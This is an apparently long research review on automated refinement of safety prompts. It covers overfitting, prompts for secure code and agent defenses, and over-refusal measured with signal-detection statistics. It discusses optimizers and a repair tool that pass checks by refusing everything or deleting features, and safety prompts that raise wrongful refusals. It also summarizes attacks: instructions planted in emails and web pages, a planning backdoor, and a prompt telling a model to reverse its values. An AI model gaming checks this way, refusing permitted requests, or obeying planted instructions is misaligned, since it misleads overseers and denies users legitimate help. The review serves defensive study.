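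In the main runs, the researchers found eight-word matches in three prompts, all of them harmless. One prompt contained a stock mathematical phrase, and the other two contained a pattern of true-or-false answer options. The mathematical phrase occurs only in the test data, which the optimizer model never received, so that match must be a coincidence.

Lucky selection may not fully explain the results of those runs either. In eight of the 17, the researchers returned the last prompt, whether or not it had scored best. Based on the published figures, these eight prompts gained an average of 7.8 points in validation but only 3.4 on the test. The optimizer model had read the validation cases, so it may have written rules that fit them too closely, even without copying any text. But with only eight small runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

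### A large loss that may not be overfitting

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports by far the worst result. Singh re-implemented GEPA and used it to tune prompts for GPT-4o-mini on 30 arithmetic word problems. On 50 test problems, the seed prompt scored 62.4%, while the refined prompts from five runs averaged 34.0%. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting on a small working set.

All five runs used the same 50 test problems, so each problem is worth two percentage points. That is a small test set, but a drop of 28 points is about 14 problems, which is too many to explain by chance alone.

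The working scores are a bigger problem for Singh's explanation. An overfitted prompt should do far better on the cases it was tuned on than on new ones. In the one run for which Singh gives working scores, the refined prompt solved 40.0% of the working problems, not much more than its 34.0% average on the test. Oddly, the seed prompt solved 33.3% of the working problems but 62.4% of the test problems. If the working problems were harder, refinement may really have made the model much worse at easier ones. If Singh measured the two scores under different conditions, much of the drop in test score after refinement may not be real. Singh also says in the appendix that some other working scores need verification, because no whole number of problems out of 30 could produce them.

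The loss didn't recur elsewhere in the study. On logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts and the seed prompt both averaged 79.2%. The open model Llama 3.1 8B started at around 70% on the arithmetic and scored 71.1% with GEPA's prompts.

So the 34.0% is a reason to test a refined prompt against its seed before deploying it, but it's poor evidence of how often refinement makes a prompt worse. The 70.0% scored by a fixed prompt with instructions for solving mathematics problems may be a more useful result. A developer with only 30 cases should at least try writing the prompt by hand.

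### Choosing prompts by a noisy score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, provide better evidence on how often refinement backfires. They built an optimizer, BudgetAPO, for developers who are limited to a few hundred runs of the target model. It scores every candidate prompt on the same 10 to 25 cases and shows the optimizer model up to three failures. They tested it with five target models on seven tasks, including multi-step reading questions, programming and graduate-level exams, and ran each combination three times with a budget of 250 runs.

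BudgetAPO changed the seed prompt in 91 of these 105 searches, and 13% of the changed prompts scored more than a point below the seed on the held-out test. Two older optimizers, MIPROv2 and aPSF, always changed the prompt, and 27% of MIPROv2's prompts and 30% of aPSF's scored more than a point below the seed. The seed was only "You are a helpful assistant", so a carefully written safety prompt would be harder to improve and easier to damage.

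To see how well search scores predicted test scores, Liu and colleagues took one search for each of the 35 combinations, re-scored about a dozen of its prompts on 40 test cases, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores put the prompts in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The median correlation was 0.20, and it was zero or negative in 13 of the 34 searches where they could calculate it.

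The prompts with the highest search scores still beat the seed by 3.9 points on average on those test cases. They also beat the average candidate from their own search by a median of 1.7 points. An optimizer can therefore rank its candidates poorly and still return a useful one, as long as many of them improve on the seed.

The true relationship is probably stronger than 0.20. Scores on 40 test cases are noisy, and the comparison mostly included prompts that had already done well in the search, which makes any ranking harder to predict.

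Noise in the search score also depends on the task. With ten cases, the standard error was about 15 points on the graduate-level questions, where each answer is either right or wrong, and about 7 points on a task that gives partial credit for following instructions. Scores from a safety judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" are about as noisy as those on the graduate-level questions when failures are common. Halving the error takes four times as many cases, which costs more money. GEPA's selection set in this comparison had up to 300 cases, more than the whole budget on most tasks, and GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs.

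### What separates the good results from the bad

A larger set of cases and a steadier score should both narrow the gap, and one study with both found almost no gap. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used a language model to extract facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether a patient had kidney failure. Three differently worded prompts asked for the same facts. One prompt often gave different answers from the other two, so a larger model rewrote it in two rounds, which cut the targeted disagreements on 150 notes from 547 to 75.

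Murin then compared the three prompts on 150 previously unused notes. The median Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 on both sets of notes. Each note supplied 17 facts, each marked "yes", "no" or "not documented", and the model ran at its least random setting, so the scores were much steadier than a verdict on 24 research reports.

This is weaker support for generalization than it seems. Murin measured agreement among the three prompts, not their accuracy. The loop rewrote only one of them, and a median over many facts could easily hide overfitting in the few that the loop targeted.

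The deep-research agent improved on 500 new tasks after tuning with only 48, so the number of cases alone doesn't determine whether gains hold on new ones. A small set makes the measured gain unreliable, but the real gain depends on whether there is something general to learn.

The largest gains on new cases came where the seed prompt did badly. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 44.7% to 71.1% on the privacy test but gained only 2.3 points on the exam questions, where it started at 81.0%. The seed prompt also failed on more than a quarter of the hearsay cases, but refinement barely helped there.

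A plausible explanation is that the successful prompts stated a requirement common to every case. On the privacy task, the model always had to remove identifying details. On the reading questions, the scoring program penalized extra words, and the refined prompt told the model to give the shortest possible answer. One of the models made its largest gains from BudgetAPO on these questions. But whether a statement is hearsay depends on why someone offers it, so a rule that corrects one case can easily cause an error in another.

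Safety prompts probably need both kinds of rule. If a pharmacy chatbot never checks the maximum dose, a refined prompt could add that check as a general requirement for most drugs. But how to answer someone who asks how many pills are dangerous depends on the conversation, and I expect progress there to look more like progress on hearsay.

**Detail of feedback.** An optimizer model has a better chance of finding a general rule if its feedback explains why an output failed. GEPA normally gave the deep-research agent's optimizer model a separate score and comment for each part of the reward. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also tested replacing these with a single number per task. The average gain on 120 held-out tasks fell from 0.075 to −0.021. Each figure averages only two runs, and the negative one is too close to zero to show harm, but the improvement had evidently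 disappeared. Scoring every output three times to reduce noise made the two runs more alike but didn't improve the average gain, which was 0.059.

BudgetAPO's results on feedback are harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues replaced one of the three failed examples with a summary of failures, test scores fell by an average of 8.8 points across three tasks, mostly because of a 20.6-point drop on the reading questions. But when they removed all the failed examples, scores on the same questions fell by only 1.1 points, so missing detail can't be the main reason for the larger drop.

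At the extreme, Lin and colleagues give the optimizer model only a total score for each prompt. In their method, ReElicit, the model names a few features that might matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format, and rates every earlier prompt on each. A statistical model then estimates which combination of features is worth trying next, and the optimizer model writes a prompt to match.

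Over ten reasoning and knowledge tasks, with 30 prompts per search, ReElicit matched or beat a method that ignored all earlier scores in 78% of comparisons. Its best prompts averaged 76.8% on logical expressions, against 71.9% for the other method, but 57.1% against 59.5% on a broad knowledge test. So total scores alone can guide a search, even though a single number did not help the deep-research agent's optimizer. This is probably because most of Lin and colleagues' totals covered 250 or 500 questions, while GEPA worked from three tasks at a time.

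Overfitting is still possible when the cases are withheld, as it was in program repair when the tests were hidden. ReElicit keeps the highest-scoring of its 30 prompts, and Lin and colleagues report that prompt's score on the same questions they used for the search. Some of that score must be luck, and their experiments can't show how much. A company that tuned a prompt on weekly safety-incident rates could find out by running the winning prompt for another week, because the new conversations would be held-out cases.

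## Do safety gains carry over to different settings?

Developers tend to tune prompts on cases they wrote or generated themselves. But real users ask for different things in different words, and the attacks and the target model can change too. The most direct evidence on whether safety gains persist through such changes comes from the SecureForge experiments by Einstein and colleagues.

### From synthetic coding requests to real ones

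Programmers seldom ask for insecure code, but they often get it. Einstein and colleagues therefore looked for harmless requests that lead a model to write vulnerable programs. They began with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws from the MITRE Corporation, and covered the 25 types on its top-25 list. SecureForge works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the catalogue's examples into realistic programming tasks. It removes any mention of attacks and adds phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized." The target model attempts each task, and SecureForge keeps the tasks that lead to code flagged by Semgrep.
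2. A language model rewrites each task as a related but different one, then rewrites the result, and so on. The target model attempts each version several times, which gives an estimate of how often it fails. SecureForge always moves on to a version that fails more often than the current one. It moves on to a version that fails less often with a probability equal to the ratio of the two failure rates, so it would accept a drop from 60% to 30% half the time.
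3. GEPA refines the system prompt on these tasks, with Semgrep's reports as feedback.

Stage 2 uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from a distribution without having its full formula. It was up to twice as successful at finding new failing tasks as repeatedly rewording the original task.

The search produced 500 tasks, 20 for each type of weakness. The researchers reserved half for the final test and expanded the other 250 into a corpus of 80,000. That total probably covers all ten target models, since 32 rewrites of each of the 250 tasks make 8,000. Many of these tasks are closely related, so the corpus provides far less information than 80,000 independent tasks would.

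On the 250 held-out tasks, the refined prompts significantly reduced the rate of flagged programs for all ten models, but by at most 48%. The share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed.

The GPT models also produced flagged code at a lower rate with the refined prompts than with two handwritten ones. One handwritten prompt asked for production-ready code, and the other added that a static analyzer would check the code for known weaknesses. Both are only a few sentences long, so a security engineer could probably write a better one.

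SecureForge kept only tasks on which the target model had already failed, and some of those failures were bad luck. If the "before" rate includes the runs used to select tasks, it is slightly too high, and part of the reduction would have happened without changing the prompt. The comparison with the handwritten prompts avoids this problem because all the prompts ran on the same tasks after selection.

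The improvement extended to every type of weakness except code injection, in which a program executes text supplied by an attacker, and missing authentication. Einstein and colleagues suspect that the optimizer model, which had information about the unit tests, encouraged a way of passing them that is prone to injection. Missing authentication often depends on the design of a whole application and is hard to fix in a single file.

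All 25 types of weakness appeared in both the working and the held-out tasks, so the synthetic test can't measure how a refined prompt handles a type absent from tuning. The real requests are a better test of that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced them by condensing coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection into 203 standalone Python tasks. It was instructed to keep every detail the user had given and leave out the agent's solution.

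On these tasks, the refined prompts raised the joint rate, the share of programs that both passed their tests and triggered no Semgrep rule, by up to 13.5%. The strongest GPT models benefited most. The 13.5% isn't comparable with the 48%, because the joint rate also rises when more of the code works. There was also less to fix, since only 22 of the 203 tasks had introduced a new weakness that Semgrep could detect in the original sessions, whereas SecureForge had chosen its synthetic tasks because they produced such weaknesses.

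This is good evidence that the prompts contain more than tricks for one generator's style, since GEPA had no real requests to work from. But the evidence doesn't cover everything a coding agent does, because the target models wrote new Python files in a single turn, while programmers often ask for changes to existing code over a long conversation.

Both tests also relied on Semgrep, which had guided the optimization, and a related experiment suggests this could matter a lot. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave coding models the warnings from analyzers, then measured security with an LLM judge that they had validated against human reviewers. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the judge found a significant security gain in only two of them.

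Their methods correct individual programs rather than a system prompt, and a gain that misses statistical significance may still be real, so SecureForge's gains might not shrink as much. The released SecureForge toolkit also works with CodeQL, so developers could easily run a partial test by refining a prompt against one analyzer and grading it with the other.

### Prompts for agents that use tools

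*SafeEvolve* comes closer to changing both the setting and the check. It tunes safety prompts for agents, models that act through tools such as email or a booking system. It tunes these prompts in simulated environments that a language model wrote as small Python programs. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had finished its task, obeyed a planted instruction or helped with a harmful request.

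The researchers then tested the agents on existing benchmarks, each with its own tasks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn hide malicious instructions in web pages, emails and other material the agent reads. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful.

Most of the results come from agents whose weights the researchers had also trained, but one experiment changed only the prompt. It used two small open models, and lower numbers are better throughout:

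| | Qwen3.5-4B, base | Qwen3.5-4B, refined prompt | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | 2.4% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| AgentDyn, attacks that succeed | 6.9% | 6.2% | 19.6% | 7.7% |
| AgentHarm, harm score out of 100 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

All six results improved. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, except Qwen3-4B, which completed fewer on AgentDyn. The settings may have differed only modestly, because the simulated tasks appear to use some of the same attack types as AgentDojo.

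It is less clear that refinement caused the improvement. *SafeEvolve* prints the seed prompt and a refined prompt in full, and they are very similar. Both tell the agent to treat web pages and emails as evidence rather than instructions, and both end with the same sentence telling it not to use tools to help with harmful requests and to offer a safe alternative. The edits concern missing details in tool calls, pointless repetition, and when to continue after noticing a planted instruction.

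Yet refusals on AgentHarm rose from 29% to 49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 7% to 35% for Qwen3-4B. An unchanged sentence is unlikely to explain these increases. More likely, the base scores come from agents with no safety prompt, in which case the seed prompt may account for most of the increase. The results don't include a separate score for the seed prompt, so it is unknown how much of the gain from refinement carries over. The edits are at least general, since none of them mentions a particular hotel, email or attack.

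In a more worrying experiment, the researchers kept rewriting the prompt while they trained the agent's weights. The system accepted a rewrite only if it raised the average reward on a set of simulated tasks without a serious loss of safety or usefulness on those tasks. With both models, these agents did worse on the safety measures of all three benchmarks than agents trained with a fixed refined prompt. Some of the differences are tiny, but for Qwen3.5-4B the success rate of attacks on AgentDyn was 10.7% instead of 5.0%, and the harm score was 43.6 instead of 33.9.

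The weights changed along with the prompt, so the rewrites may not be the only cause. But every rewrite had passed a before-and-after comparison on simulated tasks, and the agents still did worse on the benchmarks.

### How narrow rules pile up

An optimizer that adds a rule after each failure can produce a prompt that works well on familiar cases but poorly on harder or different ones. *TextReg* calls this "prompt distributional overfitting" and studies it on reasoning puzzles, which can easily be made harder without changing the nature of the task. In these puzzles, the target model either works out the order of several objects from clues or tracks objects through a series of swaps. The researchers tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven.

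The invented pharmacy would face a comparable change if it tuned its prompt on questions about one drug and then received questions about several drugs taken together.

TextGrad's prompts raised scores on new three-object puzzles from 91.0% to 92.2% for ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% for swaps. Over 12 rounds, the prompts grew from 41 tokens to an average of 351. On seven-object puzzles with two other target models, the average score was 42.0% with the seed prompt, 43.2% after nine rounds and 39.8% at the end. Testing only on three-object puzzles would have missed this decline.

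*TextReg* describes what goes wrong as a product:

**inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)**

A rule's scope measures, from 0 to 1, how relevant the rule is across the inputs the prompt should handle. In a task about counting objects, an instruction to list every item before counting has a high scope, while a reminder that tomatoes count as vegetables has a low one. A 300-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.1 has an inefficiency of 270, while a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10.

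Nobody can measure scope exactly, so instead of calculating it, the system uses a language model to classify each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for a particular case or a change of style. The system accepts only the general rules. It also keeps a list of earlier rules, because a correction that comes up repeatedly is more likely to be general.

After each rewrite, the system checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower. If so, it has the optimizer model shorten or broaden it. These steps do much more than an instruction to generalize, which did not help agents in the compiler experiments by Guan and colleagues.

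The table gives average scores across four target models that the researchers had not used for tuning. The version of TextGrad with more attempts tried eight rewrites per round so that it would make about as many calls to the optimizer model as TextReg.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | "Think step by step" | TextGrad | TextGrad with more attempts | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
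| Ordering, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

On the ordering puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did worse than a standard, unoptimized request to think step by step. TextReg's prompts recovered the loss and did best on all four tests, but they scored slightly below TextGrad's on new three-object puzzles, by 0.7 points on ordering and 3.8 points on swaps.

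However, much of the recovery comes from extra attempts. On swaps with seven objects, TextGrad came within half a point of TextReg when given more attempts.

Shorter prompts alone don't explain TextReg's advantage either. Its final prompts averaged 160 tokens. REVOLVE, an optimizer that tracks how the target model's answers change from round to round, produced prompts of 131 tokens that did worse on the harder puzzles. Adding a simple length penalty to TextGrad raised its scores, but they stayed below TextReg's on every test.

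The main comparison changes both the target model and the difficulty, and the change of model accounts for some of the drop in scores. TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% on seven-object swaps with Llama 3 8B after tuning on Qwen2.5 7B. Tuning on Llama 3 8B instead raised the score to 47.6%. The same change raised TextReg's score only from 48.3% to 50.8%. With another model, Phi-3.5 Mini, neither optimizer's score changed by much more than a percentage point. So TextGrad's long prompts sometimes contained instructions that helped one model and hurt another, and TextReg apparently removed many of them.

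### Longer constitutions for robots

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite advice about length. It compared 339 "constitutions," lists of rules that a developer places at the start of a model's prompt, and the longer ones tended to score better in its tests.

The target model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, received an instruction and a description or picture of the situation. For example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model had to decide whether the instruction violated the constitution. The researchers graded its answers against people's judgments, so the grades didn't depend on the system that had written the rules.

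They generated many of the rules from photographs of homes and offices that an image model had made more dangerous, for example by adding a chainsaw to a table. A language model then amended the rules by repeatedly imagining a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which might stop it from performing life-saving surgery, so an amendment tells it to minimize harm instead.

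Each constitution received two scores, one of them adversarial. For the adversarial score, a passage in the prompt told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. This imitates a model that an attacker has compromised.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement with people, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
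| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 32 generated rules, ten rounds | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Longer constitutions helped mainly in the adversarial test. Under normal conditions, agreement with people was 87.7% with the longest constitution and 88.8% with a 929-character one based on the idea of a good person. The short one scored only 61.3% in the adversarial test. It depended on the model's own sense of what is good, whereas a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing to a model with reversed values.

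That largely reconciles the two studies. A short, general prompt relies on the target model to work out what each situation requires. It works well if the model's judgment is sound, and it is more flexible in new situations. Detailed rules matter more when the model's judgment is poor or an attacker has interfered with it. A safety prompt may have to handle both conditions, so a developer can't choose its length by testing under only one.

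The two studies also produced their rules differently. TextGrad wrote corrections for particular failures, whereas the robot amendments responded to imagined counterexamples and never to benchmark questions. Sermanet and colleagues found that repeated amendments made narrow rules more general. The rules grew longer partly because they covered more situations, nearly the opposite of what happened to TextGrad's prompts.

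Amending the Three Laws, however, tripled their length and lowered both scores, possibly because the laws were already general. The amendments mostly added exceptions, which give a model with reversed values more excuses. The best score in the table is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest among hundreds of constitutions tested on the same questions.

*SafeEvolve* avoids applying narrow rules everywhere by keeping a "skill bank" of short procedures alongside its prompt and giving the agent only the few that match the current task. For Qwen3.5-4B, general skills alone reduced the harm score on AgentHarm from 56.5 to 30.6. Adding task-specific skills and notes on common mistakes lowered it to 16.8. Against planted instructions on AgentDojo, the general skills alone did just as well as they did with these additions.

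A pharmacy could do something similar by giving its chatbot the rule about one painkiller only when a customer mentions that drug. The rule would then be less likely to make the chatbot too cautious about vitamins.

### New kinds of attack

A defense tuned against some attacks may fail against attacks with a different structure. *SafeEvolve* tested its full system on three families of attack from Agent Security Bench, a separate benchmark that the researchers had kept out of tuning. The success rate of malicious instructions placed directly in the user's message fell from 89.3% with the original model to 71.9% with the full system. The rate fell from 10.5% to 0.5% for instructions hidden in outside material, and from 20.0% to 2.5% for a backdoor that interferes with the agent's planning.

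This agent combined evolved written guidance with newly trained weights, so the test doesn't show what a refined prompt would achieve by itself. But the guidance seems to have mattered. A version trained with the same reward but without the guidance was much more vulnerable to the backdoor than the original model, and attacks on it succeeded 91.0% of the time.

Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on seven dangerous commands that an earlier attack had extracted from a model driving a car. A second model received each command with images of the road and decided whether to block it. With one set of robot laws, it classified five of the seven correctly, and after five rounds of amendments, all seven. But seven cases are very few, and the same model also classified all seven correctly without a constitution when its prompt included an instruction to reason first and a warning about tricks.

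These tests used fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing a request until something works. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* that fixed defensive text adapts poorly to such variety.

### Other target models

Companies often replace their target models, and Einstein and colleagues warn that a prompt tuned to make one model's code secure may not work for another. They recommend running SecureForge again for each model.

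Results from other studies are mixed. Agrawal and colleagues' privacy prompt kept most of its benefit when it moved from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini. *SafeEvolve* applied the guidance it had developed with Qwen3.5-4B to three other models without further tuning. One, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved only slightly, perhaps because it couldn't follow the guidance reliably. Another, with 8 billion parameters, became safer on all three benchmarks but sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack.

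The robot constitutions also carried over between models and to a different source of data. Sermanet and colleagues generated rules from altered photographs, then tested them on scenarios based on hospital injury reports. A set of six rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 89.7% to 94.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%. The test had only 163 human labels, so five percentage points is about eight answers. Asimov's Three Laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 92.0% but lowered Gemini's to 87.6%.

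Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied such transfers on a much larger scale, with 82 models from 24 providers. Their defense was simpler than a refined system prompt: one example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's message. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples against 99 attacks and kept the best example. They then gave these examples to other models and measured how often 550 attacks succeeded.

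They also measured how similarly the models behaved by sending them all the same questions, converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculating the distance between each pair of models. The less alike two models were, the less an example tuned on one protected the other.

For 30 of the models, the researchers could compare an example borrowed from the model with the most similar behavior with one borrowed from a model by the same provider. The first reduced the success rate of attacks by 32.7 percentage points and the second by 28.6, according to a program that looked for refusal phrases. According to an LLM judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Choosing by behavior therefore worked better than choosing by provider, but only by 0.9 points in the judge's results.

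When the program counted refusals, an example tuned for one model worked no better on another model from the same provider than a randomly chosen example. Most of the protection came from including any refusal at all, and tuning added little on the new model. Similarly, a refined safety prompt may still work on a new model because of an obvious instruction that was already in the seed prompt, so the developer should test the seed prompt on that model too.

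On attacks not used in tuning, the models' own best examples prevented some harmful answers but also caused about as many extra refusals of harmless requests.

Examples transferred more easily when the underlying model stayed the same. Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 different system prompts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Borrowed examples beat random ones for 91% of the system prompts, and 10 of the 21 system prompts used for tuning led to the same example. A company therefore has less reason to worry when it rewrites other parts of its system prompt than when it changes its model. However, a single refusal example is much simpler than a page of safety rules and may transfer more easily.

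## Do refined prompts pass by refusing more?

The repair tool Kali often passed weak tests by removing the faulty feature, and an optimizer model can take the same shortcut through refusal. If every case in the working set is a harmful request and the check measures only whether the reply was safe, a prompt that tells the target model to decline everything gets a perfect score.

Such a check is one-sided. A two-sided check also includes harmless requests and penalizes over-refusal, which means declining them because they resemble harmful ones. SecureForge's unit tests were a similar safeguard for code, since a model that wrote no working program would have failed them.

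Suppose the invented pharmacy tries four prompts on 100 requests for help with a dangerous overdose and 100 harmless look-alikes, such as a parent asking how much of a painkiller is too much for a child. These figures are made up too:

| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 70% | 96% | 83% |
| Refuse everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
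| Refuse anything that sounds risky | 98% | 59% | 78.5% |
| Refuse when the customer seems to intend harm | 93% | 94% | 93.5% |

On harmful requests alone, the prompt that refuses everything scores highest, and the one that refuses anything risky comes second. When harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are included, both score lower than the seed prompt. The second prompt is the more realistic danger, because any reviewer would reject an instruction to refuse everything, but "refuse anything that sounds risky" looks like sensible caution.

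### Better judgment or more caution

Safety instructions often increase refusals of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which the harm appears only when the model combines several pieces of information. Adding a system prompt with instructions to consider that combined harm before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe responses from 78% to 99%. It also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless but sensitive requests from 2.3% to 13.3%. For gpt-oss-20b, safe responses rose from 68% to 97% and wrongful refusals from 4.7% to 11.7%.

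Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate judgment from caution with signal detection theory, a method common in psychology. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

**discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

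The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. In the pharmacy's table, the seed prompt and the prompt to refuse anything risky both have a d′ of about 2.3, and only c differs. The prompt about intent raises d′ to 3.0.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives, and ran them on 13 models. The prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed direct answers, and it shifted in the same direction on every model. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied across models.

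Clearer instructions didn't reliably improve judgment either. Replacing a vague priority with explicit conditions and a default for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ only rose from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be chance. A model with those average values would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%.

People wrote all of these prompts, so the results don't show what an optimizer could achieve. The three commercial models also answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The analysis counts only outright refusals, so a prompt that led a model to respond to a harmful request with a safe alternative would appear to worsen the model's judgment.

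### An audit of both errors

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, most of them a few generations old. Here are four of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look unsafe, with a smaller set of truly harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
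|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that it isn't enough for evaluations to report only wrongful refusals or only unsafe answers. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. DeepSeek's model had the lowest rate of wrongful refusals, while Qwen's and Llama's models had almost the same rate of unsafe answers. Airavata did badly on both measures, so although it refused often, it evidently refused the wrong requests.

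With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench found a strong link between safety and over-refusal among 25 models. But the four models above are enough to show that neither rate can substitute for the other.

A weak correlation between models also doesn't mean a developer can make one model more cautious without a tradeoff. Qwen's model and Airavata differ in their training, which a new system prompt doesn't change. In the experiments by Gupta and Tanwisuth, new system prompts mostly raised or lowered both refusal rates together.

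Over-refusal is easier to measure than unsafe answering. Al Hasan and Biswas used two LLM judges, whose over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99. For unsafe answers, the correlation was only 0.36, largely because the judges treated disclaimers and partial help differently. Harmless prompts therefore give an optimizer a fairly reliable signal, but including them doesn't correct a judge's errors on harmful prompts.

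### Refining against both errors

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents SGASA, a loop that works on both errors at once. During refinement, a single model acts as the target, the optimizer and the checker, and it refines a written safety guideline that goes into its own context.

1. The loop starts from a small, balanced set of labeled requests, some harmful and some harmless look-alikes. The model writes more of each kind and keeps those whose label it confirms in a majority of repeated checks. A working set and a selection set each receive 100 requests of each kind.
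2. The model drafts a guideline. Its instructions ask for rules based on intent, target and how usable the answer would be, not on wording copied from the examples.
3. It applies the guideline to the working set and starts each final answer with a tag for "refuse" or "answer." The program compares the tags with the labels and sorts the errors into missed harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones.
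4. The model receives up to eight errors of each kind and rewrites the whole guideline. A missed harmful request suggests that the guideline lacks a distinction, and a wrongful refusal suggests that a rule is too broad.
5. After four rewrites, the program compares all five versions on the selection set. It keeps the one with the highest average of two rates, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered.

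Wang and colleagues then tested the chosen guideline on held-out requests, with GPT-4o judging any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal. These are the results on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without and with guideline | Harmless requests answered, without and with guideline |
|---|---|---|
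| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% → 62.4% | 96.7% → 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% → 95.7% | 96.7% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.4% → 92.4% | 96.2% → 96.2% |

The two larger models became much safer with almost no extra refusals, so their guidelines clearly did more than make them more cautious. Some of the improvement came from prompting in general, though. A short handwritten safety prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on harmful requests to 85.7%, and the model still answered 96.2% of the harmless ones.

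The smallest model wrote a guideline that treated a fictional setting as a reason to answer, though many jailbreaks use fiction as a disguise. When Wang and colleagues gave that model the guideline written by Qwen3-8B, its average score rose from 77.6% to 92.8%, so it could follow a good guideline even though it hadn't written one.

Averaging the two rates can also give the same score to prompts that a pharmacy, for example, wouldn't consider equally good. A prompt that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one gets 90%, and so does a prompt that refuses every harmful request and answers 80% of the harmless ones.

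Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, instead capped the rate of missed attacks and let through as many harmless inputs as the cap allowed. They studied prompts for filters, which only block or pass an input. Their method, CRISP, uses held-out attacks to calculate an upper confidence bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks. If the bound is within the cap, the optimizer model loosens the prompt, using harmless inputs that the filter blocked. Otherwise, the model tightens the prompt, using attacks that the filter missed.

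The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini on attacks hidden in outside material. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. ProTeGi is an older optimizer that revises prompts using written criticism of their errors.

| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 38% | 93% | 1.8 |
| ProTeGi | 15% | 78% | 1.8 |
| GEPA | 40% | 95% | 1.9 |
| CRISP, cap of 20% | 14% | 85% | 2.1 |

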